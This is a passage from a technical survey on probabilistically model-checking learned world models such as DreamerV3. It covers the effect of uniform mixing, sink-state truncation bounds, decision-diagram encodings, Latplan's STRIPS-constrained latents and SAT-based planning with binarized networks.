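The product form also limits which distributions a row can represent. Suppose a ball goes left or right with probability one half, and two binary variables both record the side. Only the codes 00 and 11 are possible. Each variable is 0 or 1 with probability one half, so the product gives all four codes a probability of 0.25. Half of the probability therefore goes to 01 and 10, which place the ball on both sides at once. If eight variables record the side, the two possible codes together get only $2/256$, or 0.8%. Every single-variable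 prediction is still correct, so a test that scores the variables one at a time would not detect the error.

Training works against this. Hafner and colleagues train DreamerV3 with a loss that makes codes easier to predict, and they say this allows the predictor to treat the variables separately. The loss could therefore push the encoder to store the side in one variable. This still needs to be tested in any particular model, for instance at moments with two clearly different outcomes.

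Other architectures give rows of a different form. In the grid-world model of Meyer and colleagues, each of the 32 outcomes fixes all tokens at once, so a row can represent the two-sided ball exactly. IRIS predicts each token of a frame conditioned on the earlier ones, so it can keep them consistent, but computing a row requires exploring a tree of partial frames.

One can find the largest entries of a Dreamer row without writing out the whole row, by sorting the classes of each variable by probability, starting with the code that has the most likely class for every variable, and generating the remaining codes in order of decreasing probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most $1/\tau$ codes can have a probability of $\tau$ or more, so a threshold of 0.5% leaves at most 200 successors per row. How much probability these successors cover depends on how concentrated the distribution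 is, and DreamerV3 limits this concentration by design.

### Uniform mixing in DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, confirm that the 1% of uniform noise enters the encoder's distributions as well as the predictor's. They had seen occasional spikes in the KL losses, and the mixture prevents them because no distribution can become deterministic. With 32 classes, the probability of class $k$ for variable $i$ is

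$$p_i(k) = 0.99\, q_i(k) + \frac{0.01}{32},$$

where $q_i$ is the network's own output. Vitalab (2023), in a summary of DreamerV3, describes the code as 32 such variables, and *Mind Dreamer* (2026) lists 32 variables with 32 classes for the DreamerV3 model that it uses as a baseline. The number of classes depends on the model's size. According to Hafner and colleagues, it is 16 with 12 million parameters, 32 with 50 million and 64 in the default model with 200 million, while the number of variables stays the same.

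The consequences for a transition table follow by arithmetic. This is a derivation from the published settings, not a measurement on a trained model.

Every code has a probability of at least $(0.01/32)^{32}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-113}$, at every step. The agent can therefore reach an unsafe code in every model, under every policy and from every starting point, so checking whether it can do so doesn't distinguish one model or policy from another. If episodes never end and the label depends on the code alone, the maximum and minimum probabilities of eventually reaching an unsafe code, taken over all policies, are both 1, regardless of what the network has learned.

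Mixing can also distort bounded queries. Suppose a code is unsafe whenever one particular variable takes one particular class. Mixing alone produces that class with probability $0.01/32 = 0.0003125$ per step. The resulting chance of reaching an unsafe code is about 0.5% over 15 steps and $1 - 0.9996875^{1000}$, or about 27%, over 1,000 steps. A checker would report this risk even if the network itself gave the class zero probability.

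The mixture also spreads probability over a huge number of codes. If the network is certain about every variable, the most likely class of each gets probability $0.99 + 0.01/32 \approx 0.9903$. The most likely code then gets $0.9903^{32}$, or about 0.73, and a path that follows the most likely code for ten steps has a probability of only about 4%. Another 992 codes ($32 \times 31$) differ from the most likely one in exactly one variable, and adding them to the row raises its total to about 0.96. The next table continues the calculation, assuming the network is certain at every code it reaches.

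| Successors kept per row | Variables that may differ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.04 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 993 | at most 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 477,649 | at most 2 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Keeping nearly half a million successors per row would still lose almost a third of the probability within 100 steps. A real network's predictions are less certain than this one's, so the probability in each row is even more spread out. The number of classes hardly matters, since the most likely code still has a probability of about 0.73 with 64 classes.

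Using $q_i$ in place of $p_i$ removes the mixture, so a completely certain network has one successor per row, apart from the tiny probabilities that a softmax always leaves. DreamerV2 had no such mixture, and Hafner and colleagues list it among the changes they made for DreamerV3. The substitution also changes the model that the checker analyses. The encoder mixes in the same noise during training, so even when it is completely certain, about 27% of the training codes contain at least one class other than those it predicted. The recurrent network was trained only on codes sampled with this noise.

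The network may also have learned from the noise to ignore a single wrong class. Changing one variable at a time in recorded codes, and comparing the predictions and labels before and after, would test this. If neither changes much, the 992 neighbours are practically copies of the likeliest code, and removing the noise does little harm. If a single change turns a safe situation into an unsafe one, the noise affects the result and should not simply be deleted.

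### Truncation with a sink state

Even without the mixture, most rows are too long to store in full, so some successors must be dropped, but their probability must still be accounted for. The cart from the first example shows why. At each step, "slow" causes a collision with probability 0.1 and keeps the cart in the corridor with probability 0.6, while "fast" causes a collision with probability 0.2. The true maximum collision probability is 0.25, which the cart reaches by always choosing "slow".

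Suppose that one drops every successor with a probability below 0.15. This removes the collision after "slow". If one rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, "slow" looks perfectly safe and the maximum falls to 0.2, with no sign that anything is missing. A sink state keeps the loss visible. It is an absorbing state that receives the 0.1, and the other probabilities stay as they were. The checker then answers two queries:

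- The maximum probability of reaching a collision is 0.2, from "fast".
- The maximum probability of reaching a collision or the sink is $0.1/(1 - 0.6) = 0.25$, from "slow".

The true maximum lies between these two numbers. The lower one includes only collisions along transitions that the table kept. The upper one is computed as if every discarded transition ended in a collision. Both bounds hold for each policy, so they also hold for the maxima.

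Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, worked this method out for transformers that generate a sequence token by token. Each state is the sequence so far, and each transition adds a token. Starting from an input, their program expands the states level by level:

1. Every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% gets its own successor state. The rest of the probability goes to a low-probability sink.
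2. If the probability of the whole path falls below $10^{-4}$, the path also ends in that sink.
3. If the sequence breaks a given grammar, the path ends in a sink for invalid sequences.
4. If the path is still unfinished after 20 tokens, it ends in a sink for truncated sequences.

The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computes the probability of reaching each label. For a property $\varphi$ of completed sequences, the probability $P_M$ in the full model and the probability $P_D$ in the truncated one satisfy

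$$P_D(\varphi) \le P_M(\varphi) \le P_D(\varphi) + P_D(\text{low}) + P_D(\text{invalid}) + P_D(\text{truncated}).$$

The lower bound holds because every path in the truncated model is also a path in the full model, with the same probability. The upper bound comes from assuming that every diverted path would have satisfied $\varphi$. If the grammar guarantees that no continuation can repair an invalid sequence, the term for invalid sequences drops out.

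A refinement loop can narrow the interval. It ranks each discarded transition by the probability of reaching its starting state multiplied by the probability of the transition. It then expands the highest-ranked transitions, adds the new branches to the model and runs PRISM again. The loop stops when the low-probability sink holds less than a chosen amount of probability or when the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

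### What truncation cost in two sequence models

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to two sequence generators, which are not world models because they don't take actions as input or predict an environment's response. The smaller one has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and turns a description of a machine part into a list of manufacturing steps. They analysed eight versions of it, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data, and built a model for each test input of each version, 37,554 in total. Building and checking a model took less than a second per input on a laptop-class computer.

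| Training data | Correct test sequences | Mean number of states | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.863 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.371 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.155 |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.093 |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.026 |

The interval widths are the average probability in the low-probability sink, because almost nothing reached the depth limit. The version trained on 15% of the data got every test sequence right, yet 9.3% of its probability went to the sink. This is possible because accuracy measures only the sequence the model produces when it always chooses the most likely token. A small graph can also leave out a lot of probability. The version trained on 10% of the data needed only 16 states, but its interval was 0.155 wide.

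Lowering the thresholds helped only a little. For 200 inputs to the version trained on 70%, reducing the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.1% changed almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.01% lowered the probability in the sink from 2.5% to 1.9%, and reducing the limit for whole paths to $10^{-6}$ left it at 1.9%. Spieker and colleagues attribute the rest to many valid alternative sequences, each too unlikely to pass the threshold. The truncated model never expands these sequences, so it can't show whether all of them are valid.

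They tested refinement on 50 inputs per version, expanding five transitions in each round. After five rounds, the median probability in the sink fell by about 1% for the version trained on the least data, from 0.929 to 0.919. For the other versions it fell by 21 to 28%, for example from 0.048 to 0.035 with 30% of the data. All the medians remained far above the target of 0.001. Refinement works well when a few high-probability branches are missing, but in these models most of the missing probability was spread across many low-probability branches. DreamerV3's mixture would cause an extreme form of the same problem.

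The larger generator has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. It writes molecules as strings of characters, and an external chemistry program labels each finished string as valid or invalid. With the same thresholds, the models for 200 short prompts had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Building a model took 485 seconds on average, or about 27 states per second, while PRISM took 43 seconds, so building accounted for more than 90% of the time. At that rate, a million states would take around ten hours, though a small transition predictor on a fast graphics card should be much faster.

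The width of the intervals is harder to determine for this generator. On average, 1.8% of the probability reached the depth limit. Spieker and colleagues say that this part dominates the gap, but they do not report the probability in the low-probability sink. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, completed strings had a mean probability of only 0.248. The probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1, so an average of at least 0.71 went to the low-probability and invalid sinks together. The intervals are narrow only if nearly all of this belongs to strings that break the grammar.

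### Why a zero is not a proof of safety

The cautious figure is the lower bound for a desirable property, such as completing a valid plan, and the upper bound for an undesirable one, such as a collision. A lower bound of zero on the probability of a collision does not show whether any of the discarded probability leads to one.

In the manufacturing model, for example, Spieker and colleagues checked whether any plan put the steps in the wrong order, such as a finishing step before the part had its basic shape. For every version trained on at least 10% of the data, the truncated models gave a probability of zero. They point out that this result covers only the paths the models kept. For the version trained on 10%, an average of 15.5% of the probability was in the sink, so the correct result is a probability between 0 and 0.155.

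Truncation is especially risky for safety properties because it removes rare events first. Suppose a robot has a 0.4% probability of collision at every step. A threshold of 0.5% removes the collision from every row, so the checker reports a lower bound of zero on the collision probability. Over 1,000 steps, the true probability is $1 - 0.996^{1000}$, or about 98%. The upper bound would reveal the problem, but the user has to request it.

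A positive result is more informative because it comes with a path to inspect. Spieker and colleagues find the most likely violating path with a standard shortest-path algorithm, using $-\ln p$ as the length of a transition with probability $p$. In the version trained on 1% of the data, the most likely violation for the worst input had a probability of 0.35% and began with a grinding step that belongs at the end. With a world model, one could decode such a path into images and see whether it shows a real accident or an impossible sequence of frames. The path proves only that the world model predicts a collision, and the environment may behave differently.

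### Adding actions and longer horizons

The sequence generators form Markov chains, and their graphs have no cycles because every token makes the sequence longer. One backward pass therefore gives the exact probabilities of the truncated model. A world model needs a separate row for each action, and its graph usually contains cycles if states recur.

Allowing a choice of actions makes the graph larger. In the earlier tree with two actions and three likely codes after each, a fixed policy would leave only $3^{15}$ (about 14 million) of the $6^{15}$ nodes at depth 15. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build models under a fixed policy in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. They describe the current state to a language model in words, read an action from its answer, and add only the successors of that action. Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain.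 In their experiments the transition probabilities come from a hand-written MDP, but a world model could supply them instead.

Gross and colleagues fix the language model's random seed because their method requires the same action every time the same state occurs. DreamerV3's policy network samples its actions after mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution, so every action has a nonzero probability. Always choosing the most likely action would meet the requirement, but the result would then apply only to that deterministic policy and would not give the maximum over all policies.

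If the checker maximizes over all policies, the maximizing policy favors the rows that lost the most probability, because the upper bound treats the sink as unsafe. Suppose every row for one action loses 1% of its probability and every row for another loses 20%. Over 15 steps, always choosing the first action puts 14% of the probability in the sink, while always choosing the second puts about 96% there. A few badly truncated rows can therefore make the upper bound useless, even if the average loss is small.

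The refinement loop needs a change for the same reason. It ranks discarded transitions by the probability of reaching their starting states, and in an MDP this probability depends on the policy. A reasonable choice is the policy that attains the current upper bound. The checker must recompute this policy after each round, because restoring some discarded transitions may change it to one that is more likely to reach others.

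Longer horizons widen the interval even without actions. If a share $\delta$ of the remaining probability moves to the sink at each step, the sink holds $1 - (1 - \delta)^T$ after $T$ steps. With $\delta = 0.1\%$, that is 1.5% after 15 steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Spieker and colleagues used a limit of 20 tokens and say they have not tested much longer sequences. Their best manufacturing model retained 97.4% of its probability within this limit. If it kept losing probability at the same rate for 1,000 steps, at most $0.974^{50}$, or about 27%, would remain.

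Loss to the sink accumulates with each pass through a cycle. The slow cart loses 0.1 on its first pass through the corridor and 0.25 in total. A query with a fixed number of steps limits the number of passes. For an unbounded query, the total loss stays small only if the loss per step is small compared with the probability that the episode ends at that step. If an episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step and a 0.1% chance of going to the sink, the sink eventually receives $0.001/0.011$, or about 9%. With a loss of 1% per step, it receives half.

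### Using counts to check the network's rows

A good way to combine counting and querying is to take the table's rows from the network and test them against the counts. If the network gives a successor a probability of 20%, but that successor never occurred in 100 independent visits to the pair of code and action, the upper confidence limit of 3.6% contradicts the network. The network may be wrong, or the code may be an incomplete state whose successors depend on its history. Comparing visits that arrived by different routes helps to distinguish the two explanations, because the route should not affect the successors if the state is complete.

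A single visit can contradict the network only if the network gave the observed successor a probability below 2.5%. Most rows in a large table will have fewer visits than a useful test requires, so testing should start with the rows that affect the result most. The refinement ranking can identify these rows by multiplying the probability of reaching each row by the probability that its transitions lead towards unsafe states. If a simulator allows it, new recordings can then start from those situations until the counts are large enough to confirm or reject the network's predictions.

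## Encoding a combinatorially large state space symbolically

An explicit transition table stores an entry for every transition it keeps, so it becomes unusable when each state has millions of likely successors. Symbolic model checkers instead write each state as a string of bits and store the transition probability as a function of those bits, in a data structure that is small when the function is regular. The size of this structure depends less on the number of states than on how regular the function is. Hand-written models tend to be regular, but trained networks usually aren't.

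### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph without cycles that represents a yes-or-no function of bits. Each inner node tests one bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1. To evaluate the function, one starts at the root, follows the edges that match the bits, and reads the value at the leaf. Representing probabilities requires a multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD), which *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) defines as a BDD whose leaves may hold values from any set.

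Suppose a cart's probability of a collision in the next step depends on three bits: an obstacle on the left (L), an obstacle on the right (R) and high speed (F). Without an obstacle the probability is 0. With one or two obstacles it is 0.1 at low speed and 0.2 at high speed. A table of this function has eight rows, but the MTBDD has only three inner nodes:

| Node | If the bit is 0, go to | If the bit is 1, go to |
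|---|---|---|
| L (root) | node R | node F |
| R | leaf 0 | node F |
| F | leaf 0.1 | leaf 0.2 |

A full tree would have seven inner nodes. The diagram is smaller because it stores identical parts only once, so L and R both lead to the same node F. It also leaves out tests that make no difference, such as the test of R when L = 1.

The function that represents an MDP's transitions takes the bits of the current state, the action and the next state. The order of the bits can determine whether the diagram is small. Suppose an action changes nothing, so the probability is 1 if the next state equals the current one and 0 otherwise. If each next bit comes right after the corresponding current bit, the diagram needs three nodes per bit: one for the current bit and two for the next bit, one for each value of the current bit. That makes 30 inner nodes for a state of 10 bits. If all the current bits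 come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 states before the comparison begins, and it has 3,069 inner nodes. For 160 bits, the first order needs 480 nodes and the second more than $10^{48}$.

Model checkers also calculate with MTBDDs. The APPLY operation combines two MTBDDs using an arithmetic operator and returns the MTBDD of the resulting function. One step of value iteration, the repeated calculation that solved the first cart example, multiplies the transition function by the current values of the next states, sums over the next-state bits, and takes the maximum over the action bits.

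*Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) explains that the model checker PRISM uses MTBDDs, which have one leaf for each distinct number, because probabilities stored as 64-bit patterns in ordinary BDDs typically compress badly. MTBDDs work well if a model has a few numbers that occur many times, such as the 1/6 of a die.

### How Storm uses diagrams

The fruit game suits decision diagrams because a short program describes it and a move changes only a few variables. Volk and colleagues built it symbolically in Storm, which stored the set of 22,469 states in 88 nodes and the 44,954 transitions in 946.

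But a compact model doesn't guarantee a fast analysis. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that typical operations make MTBDDs grow and are therefore often slow. One reason is that the result needs a value for every state. Value iteration starts with only two values, 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, but by the end nearly every state may have its own value, as the five positions did in the ball-on-a-line example. The diagram would then have about as many leaves as there are states.

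Storm therefore offers several engines:

- The sparse engine lists all transitions with nonzero probability and calculates on the list.
- The dd engine uses MTBDDs throughout.
- The hybrid engine builds the model as an MTBDD and converts only the parts that matter for the property into a list.
- The dd-to-sparse engine converts the whole model, which is useful for checking several properties.

Hensel and colleagues compared the first three engines on 96 benchmark problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory. The sparse engine solved 73, the hybrid engine 67 and the dd engine 40. The hybrid engine did not support 11 of the problems, and the dd engine did not support 42. Of the problems they supported, the engines solved 76%, 79% and 74% respectively, so most of the gap comes from missing features. Some problems could be solved only with a symbolic engine. Hensel and colleagues stress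 that the performance of the symbolic engines depends strongly on the model's structure, so the choice of benchmarks can change the comparison.

*Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) describes another approach, which combines symbolic and explicit methods. The checker first uses bisimulation to merge equivalent states on the diagram, then solves the smaller model explicitly. In the fruit game, merging removes 95% of the states. Merging would be ideal for a world model that splits each situation into many codes, but it requires those codes to have exactly equal probabilities, which a trained network seldom gives them.

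Storm builds MTBDDs from a model description, such as a program in the PRISM language, and Hensel and colleagues say that it can't efficiently turn an explicit list of transitions into an MTBDD. Querying a network for many rows and compressing them afterwards is therefore impractical, so the encoding has to start from a description of the predictor itself.

### Dreamer's code as 160 bits

At 5 bits per variable, encoding a DreamerV2 transition takes 160 bits for the current code and 160 for the next. Encoding the action takes 5 more bits if there are at most 32 actions. These counts assume a version of the model without the recurrent state, which would add 19,200 bits to both the current and the next state. The diagram would then also have to represent the recurrent network's arithmetic on all of those bits.

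Sets of codes that depend on only a few variables have small BDDs. The rule "unsafe if variable 7 has one of these five classes" tests only 5 bits, so its BDD has at most 31 inner nodes, although the rule covers about $2.3 \times 10^{47}$ codes. If a violation head depends on all 32 variables, the BDD for its unsafe set is not guaranteed to be small.

A single row of the transition function is already more difficult. Suppose the next code consists of three independent binary variables, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The row contains the products:

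| Next code | Probability | Next code | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.504 | 011 | 0.056 |
| 110 | 0.216 | 010 | 0.024 |
| 101 | 0.126 | 001 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 000 | 0.006 |

All eight values differ, so the MTBDD is a full tree with seven inner nodes and eight leaves. Three separate diagrams, one per variable, have one inner node and two leaves each. With $n$ variables, the single diagram can have $2^n$ leaves, while the separate diagrams have $2n$ in total. For Dreamer's 32 variables, separate diagrams of one row need at most 992 inner nodes and 1,024 leaves, while a single diagram may need up to $32^{32}$ leaves.

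If all three probabilities were 0.9, the product would depend only on how many variables equal 1, so it would have four possible values and the diagram would have six inner nodes. With 160 such variables, the diagram would have 12,880 inner nodes.

A diagram can stay small despite DreamerV3's uniform mixing if many values in a row repeat. If the network is certain about every variable, a code's probability depends only on how many variables differ from their most likely class, so the row has only 33 different values. The diagram checks the variables in turn and counts the differences, which takes at most 2,640 inner nodes. It represents the whole row exactly, whereas a list of 477,649 successors still left out 0.4% of the probability. But when the network is less certain and its probabilities differ from variable to variable, most of the sharing disappears.

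### When each variable depends on few others

The whole transition function also depends on the current code. Suppose that, for one action, each next variable's distribution depends on $k$ current variables. The diagram for each next variable then takes $5k$ bits of the current code and 5 bits of the next as input, so it has fewer than $2^{5(k+1)}$ inner nodes even if no parts of it repeat.

| Current variables that matter | Inner nodes per variable, at most | For all 32 variables, about |
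|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 32,767 | 1 million |
| 3 | 1,048,575 | 34 million |
| 32 | $4.7 \times 10^{49}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ |

When each variable's next value depends on only two or three variables, the model fits into a computer's memory. Hand-written models often have this form. For example, a door's next state depends only on the door, the key and the agent's position. In an ordinary neural predictor, however, every output depends on every input. Even a tiny weight changes the probabilities slightly, and a decision diagram can't merge leaves with slightly different numbers.

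One can measure how far a trained model is from the favourable case by changing one current variable at a time and recording which predictions change. One can then remove influences that are always tiny. Let $\delta$ be the largest change that this removal causes in the probability of any event about a single next variable, over all codes and actions. The probability of an event about the complete next code then changes by at most $32\delta$, and the probability of reaching an unsafe code within $T$ steps by at most $32\delta T$. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and 15 steps, the error is at most 0.048. However, recorded codes only give an estimate of $\delta$, and the bound needs a value that holds for every code the checker can visit.

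Keeping one diagram per variable solves the storage problem, but diagrams produced during the calculation can still become large. Suppose a code is unsafe if variable 1 has a certain class, and each variable of the next code depends on two variables of the current one. The probability of being unsafe after one step then depends on two variables of the current code. After two steps it can depend on four, and from the fifth step on it can depend on all 32, even though each transition is local. The diagram for this probability may still be small if values repeat, but the local structure doesn't guarantee this.

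### Counting with weights

Weighted model counting stores the weights outside the diagram. It assigns a weight to each value of each variable in a logical formula, multiplies the weights within each assignment that satisfies the formula, and adds the products. If the variables are independent and each value's weight is its probability, the sum is the probability that the formula holds.

Suppose the three-bit code from the table is unsafe if at least two bits equal 1. The BDD for this rule has four inner nodes, and one can calculate the probability from the bottom up:

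1. If exactly one of the first two bits is 1, the third decides, so the probability from there is 0.7.
2. If the first bit is 0, the second must be 1 and then the third as well, which gives $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.
3. If the first bit is 1, a second 1 is already enough, which gives $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$.
4. At the root, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.56 + 0.9 \times 0.94 = 0.902$.

Adding the four relevant products gives the same number, but this calculation doesn't require listing them. In Dreamer, the predictor supplies 1,024 probabilities for a given recurrent state and action. If the unsafe codes have a small diagram with one 32-way test per variable, one pass over the diagram gives the exact probability that the next code is unsafe, covering all $32^{32}$ successors without truncation. The recurrent state doesn't complicate this because it is a fixed input to a single step.

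The encoding becomes difficult at the second step, because its probabilities depend on which code the first step produced. The formula must contain one weight for every combination of relevant current values and next class. For each next variable and action, that is $32^3 = 32{,}768$ weights if two current variables are relevant, and $32^{33}$ if all 32 are. Each further step also adds 160 bits to the formula.

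Researchers in probabilistic inference have worked on the same problem for Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution through local dependencies. *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) connects the two fields by treating these networks as Markov chains and analysing them with MTBDDs. It contrasts BDDs and MTBDDs, which are common in model checking, with three state-of-the-art structures from inference. Those three are worth trying on a world model with local dependencies. Summing over outcomes isn't enough to find a maximum over all policies, because a policy can react to each new code. The calculation has to alternate between sums over outcomes and maxima over actions.

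### Latplan turns images into a planning problem

Planning research avoids dense networks by restricting the transition model during training so that it can be expressed in a symbolic language afterwards. The best-known example is Latplan, which takes pairs of images showing the environment before and after an unknown action and learns a model that an ordinary planner can read. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) tested the first version on three puzzles. The later journal article of the same title (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) used six domains and a much stricter transition model.

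The planner needs a STRIPS model, a standard format in which a state is a set of true propositions. Each action has preconditions, which are propositions that must be true or false beforehand, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. Latplan treats every latent bit as a proposition, so an action that changes the code 0011 to 0101 has effects that set the second bit and clear the third. Latplan writes the actions in PDDL, the usual input language of planners, encodes an initial and a goal image, and passes the problem to a planner. A decoder must then turn the codes along the plan into images because, as *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) points out, an agent can't directly interpret or execute a plan in the latent representation.

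| Domain | States | Transitions used |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 362,880, half of them reachable | 5,000 |
| 15-puzzle made from a photograph | about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ arrangements | 20,000 |
| LightsOut, 5 by 5 | 33,554,432 | 5,000 |
| LightsOut with a swirl distortion | 33,554,432 | 5,000 |
| Blocksworld, rendered in 3D | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Sokoban, one level | 23,363 reachable | 20,000 |

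Asai and colleagues tried codes of 50, 100 and 300 bits. Numbering the states of LightsOut takes only 25 bits, so even the 50-bit code leaves most bit patterns unused. They argue that finding the most compact code is difficult and unnecessary. A planner builds only the states it reaches, so a long code is less of a problem for it than for a method that covers all codes.

Some of the spare bits also changed at random even when the image stayed the same, and the decoder learned to ignore them. As a result, the planner visits the same real situation many times under different codes. Unstable bits can also disconnect the state space. If an action leads to one code of a situation and the next action starts from another code of the same situation, the planner finds no path although one exists. For safety, this error is worse than a large model, because a reachable collision could appear unreachable.

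Asai and colleagues dealt with random bits in two ways. After training, they replaced the random draw with a fixed threshold, so the same image always gives the same code. During training, they changed the prior, the distribution that the training loss pulls each bit towards. The usual prior makes each bit 1 with probability 0.5, so a bit that carries no information ends up at the threshold, where a little image noise can flip it. They used a probability of $\epsilon = 0.1$ instead. If $q$ is the encoder's probability that a bit is 1 and $H(q)$ its entropy, the penalty is

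$$-H(q) + q \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} - \ln(1-\epsilon).$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the middle term is zero and the penalty is lowest at $q = 0.5$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is lowest at $q = 0.1$, well below the threshold, so a bit stays at 0 unless the image contains clear evidence for setting it to 1.

### A transition model that can only set, clear or keep bits

An earlier version of Latplan used an unrestricted network for transitions. Translating it into rules with a random forest produced PDDL files so large that modern planners could not process them. A decision diagram of a dense Dreamer predictor would have the same size problem, since in both networks any output bit can depend on any combination of input bits.

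The remedy was the Cube-Space AutoEncoder, which builds the restrictions of STRIPS into the network. Its name comes from a cube with one state at each corner. If the three bits of a state are its corner's coordinates, moving along an edge always changes one bit, and three kinds of change describe all twelve edges. Shuffling the codes randomly among the corners leaves the graph the same, but describing the edges then takes nine kinds of change in Asai and colleagues' example. A good assignment of codes therefore makes the transition model much smaller without changing the environment.

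In the new network, an action's effect doesn't depend on the current state. The network turns each bit into a real number, adds a number that depends only on the action, and applies a threshold at 0. Say that 0 becomes −1 and 1 becomes 1:

- Adding 3 gives 2 or 4, so the action sets the bit to 1.
- Adding −3 gives −4 or −2, so the action clears it.
- Adding 0.5 gives −0.5 or 1.5, so the bit keeps its value.

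Adding the same number can't turn both 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, because the larger input always gives the larger sum. Asai and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network of this kind satisfies the STRIPS rule for every action. They train the encoder together with the transitions, so the codes adapt to the restriction. In rare cases, a scaling factor in the network becomes negative and a bit flips. They repair this by splitting the action, but the number of resulting actions grows exponentially with the number of such bits.

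The restriction increases the number of actions needed when an action's effects depend on the state. In LightsOut, pressing a button toggles up to five lights, but a STRIPS action can't toggle anything. If each light had its own bit, a button in the middle would need $2^5 = 32$ separate actions, one for each pattern of the five lights, and all 25 buttons together would need 512. That is well within Latplan's limit of 6,000 action labels, but a button that affected 20 lights would need about a million.

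Preconditions were harder to learn than effects. One version treated the bits that had the same value every time an action occurred as that action's preconditions, which misses conditions such as "these two bits must be equal". The final version learns a second model that runs backwards in time and uses that model's effects as the preconditions.

Latplan's models are deterministic by design. A planner can decide whether a plan leads from the initial code to the goal code, and some planners can find the shortest one. These results hold only for the learned model. Asai and colleagues say the images of a plan would always be valid if training converged perfectly, which it doesn't in practice. Latplan also accepts only a single goal state, while a safety property usually concerns a large set of unsafe states.

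### Binarized networks as logical formulas

Say and Sanner (2018), in *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces*, restricted the network's arithmetic instead of the form of its actions. They learned transitions with binarized neural networks, in which every weight and unit output is +1 or −1. Such a network can represent complicated interactions between variables, although each unit only counts how many of its inputs match its weights.

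For example, a unit might have inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with weights +1, +1 and −1. With a threshold of zero, it switches on exactly when at least two of the statements "$a$ is on", "$b$ is on" and "$c$ is off" hold. Six short logical clauses express this, two for each pair of statements. One switches the unit on if both statements hold, and the other switches it off if both fail. Larger units need auxiliary variables for counting, and Say and Sanner found an encoding that was faster than their earlier one on every test problem.

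The complete formula contains a copy of the network for every time step, and each copy's output is connected to the next copy's input. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, can then search for a plan. Say and Sanner used weighted MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that also minimizes the plan's cost. They compared it with a translation into binary linear programming, where the constraints are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1.

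The experiments covered four kinds of problem: moving through a maze, managing an inventory, maintaining a computer network, and escaping from a room while an enemy approaches. The neural networks had between 4 and 25 output bits, and the plans had 2 to 12 steps. For the escape problem, two hidden layers of 128 units each and 4 outputs give 260 units per step, or 3,120 for a 12-step plan.

| Result within one hour, 27 problems | MaxSAT | Binary linear programming |
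|---|---|---|
| found a plan in the learned model | 27 | 20 |
| proved that the plan was optimal | 25 | 19 |
| found a plan that works in the true model | 23 | 19 |

The linear programming translation solved the inventory problems in about half a second on average, compared with 55 seconds for the MaxSAT translation, but it did worse than MaxSAT on the larger networks.

The last row of the table comes from a repair loop. The program runs each plan in a simulator, and if the plan fails, it adds a constraint that forbids that exact sequence of actions and searches again. At most five problems needed such constraints. In the worst case, the loop has to exclude every possible sequence, or $2^{48}$ sequences for four on-off actions over 12 steps. If the "goal" is a collision, the same loop would remove false alarms. It would not find collisions that the learned model leaves out, and the networks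 had test errors of up to 3%.

*Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (2021) contributed such formulas to a solver competition, which gives developers a reason to keep improving their solvers. But the models Say and Sanner used were much simpler than Dreamer's. Their state variables were given in advance rather than learned from images, their largest state had 25 bits rather than 160, and their transitions were deterministic.

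Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) use a training loss that encourages each action to change few of the model's Boolean latents, as a STRIPS action typically does. Unchanged bits add little to the size of a decision diagram, but which bits change may still depend on all the latent bits, so the loss doesn't guarantee a small diagram. The 2026 prototype by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues has only 256 states (8 bits), so a model checker can list them all without decision diagrams.

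### A path exists, or the probability is at most p

Searching for an unsafe path with a fixed number of steps is called bounded model checking. For $T$ steps, the solver receives the formula

$$I(s_0) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\land\; \bigvee_{t=0}^{T} U(s_t),$$

where $I$ describes the initial state, $R$ the possible transitions and $U$ the unsafe states. If the formula has a solution, the solution is a path to an unsafe state. If it has none, no such path exists within $T$ steps. The result covers longer paths only if $T$ is at least the largest number of steps that any reachable state requires. In the 8-puzzle this number is 31, but for a learned model it is usually unknown.

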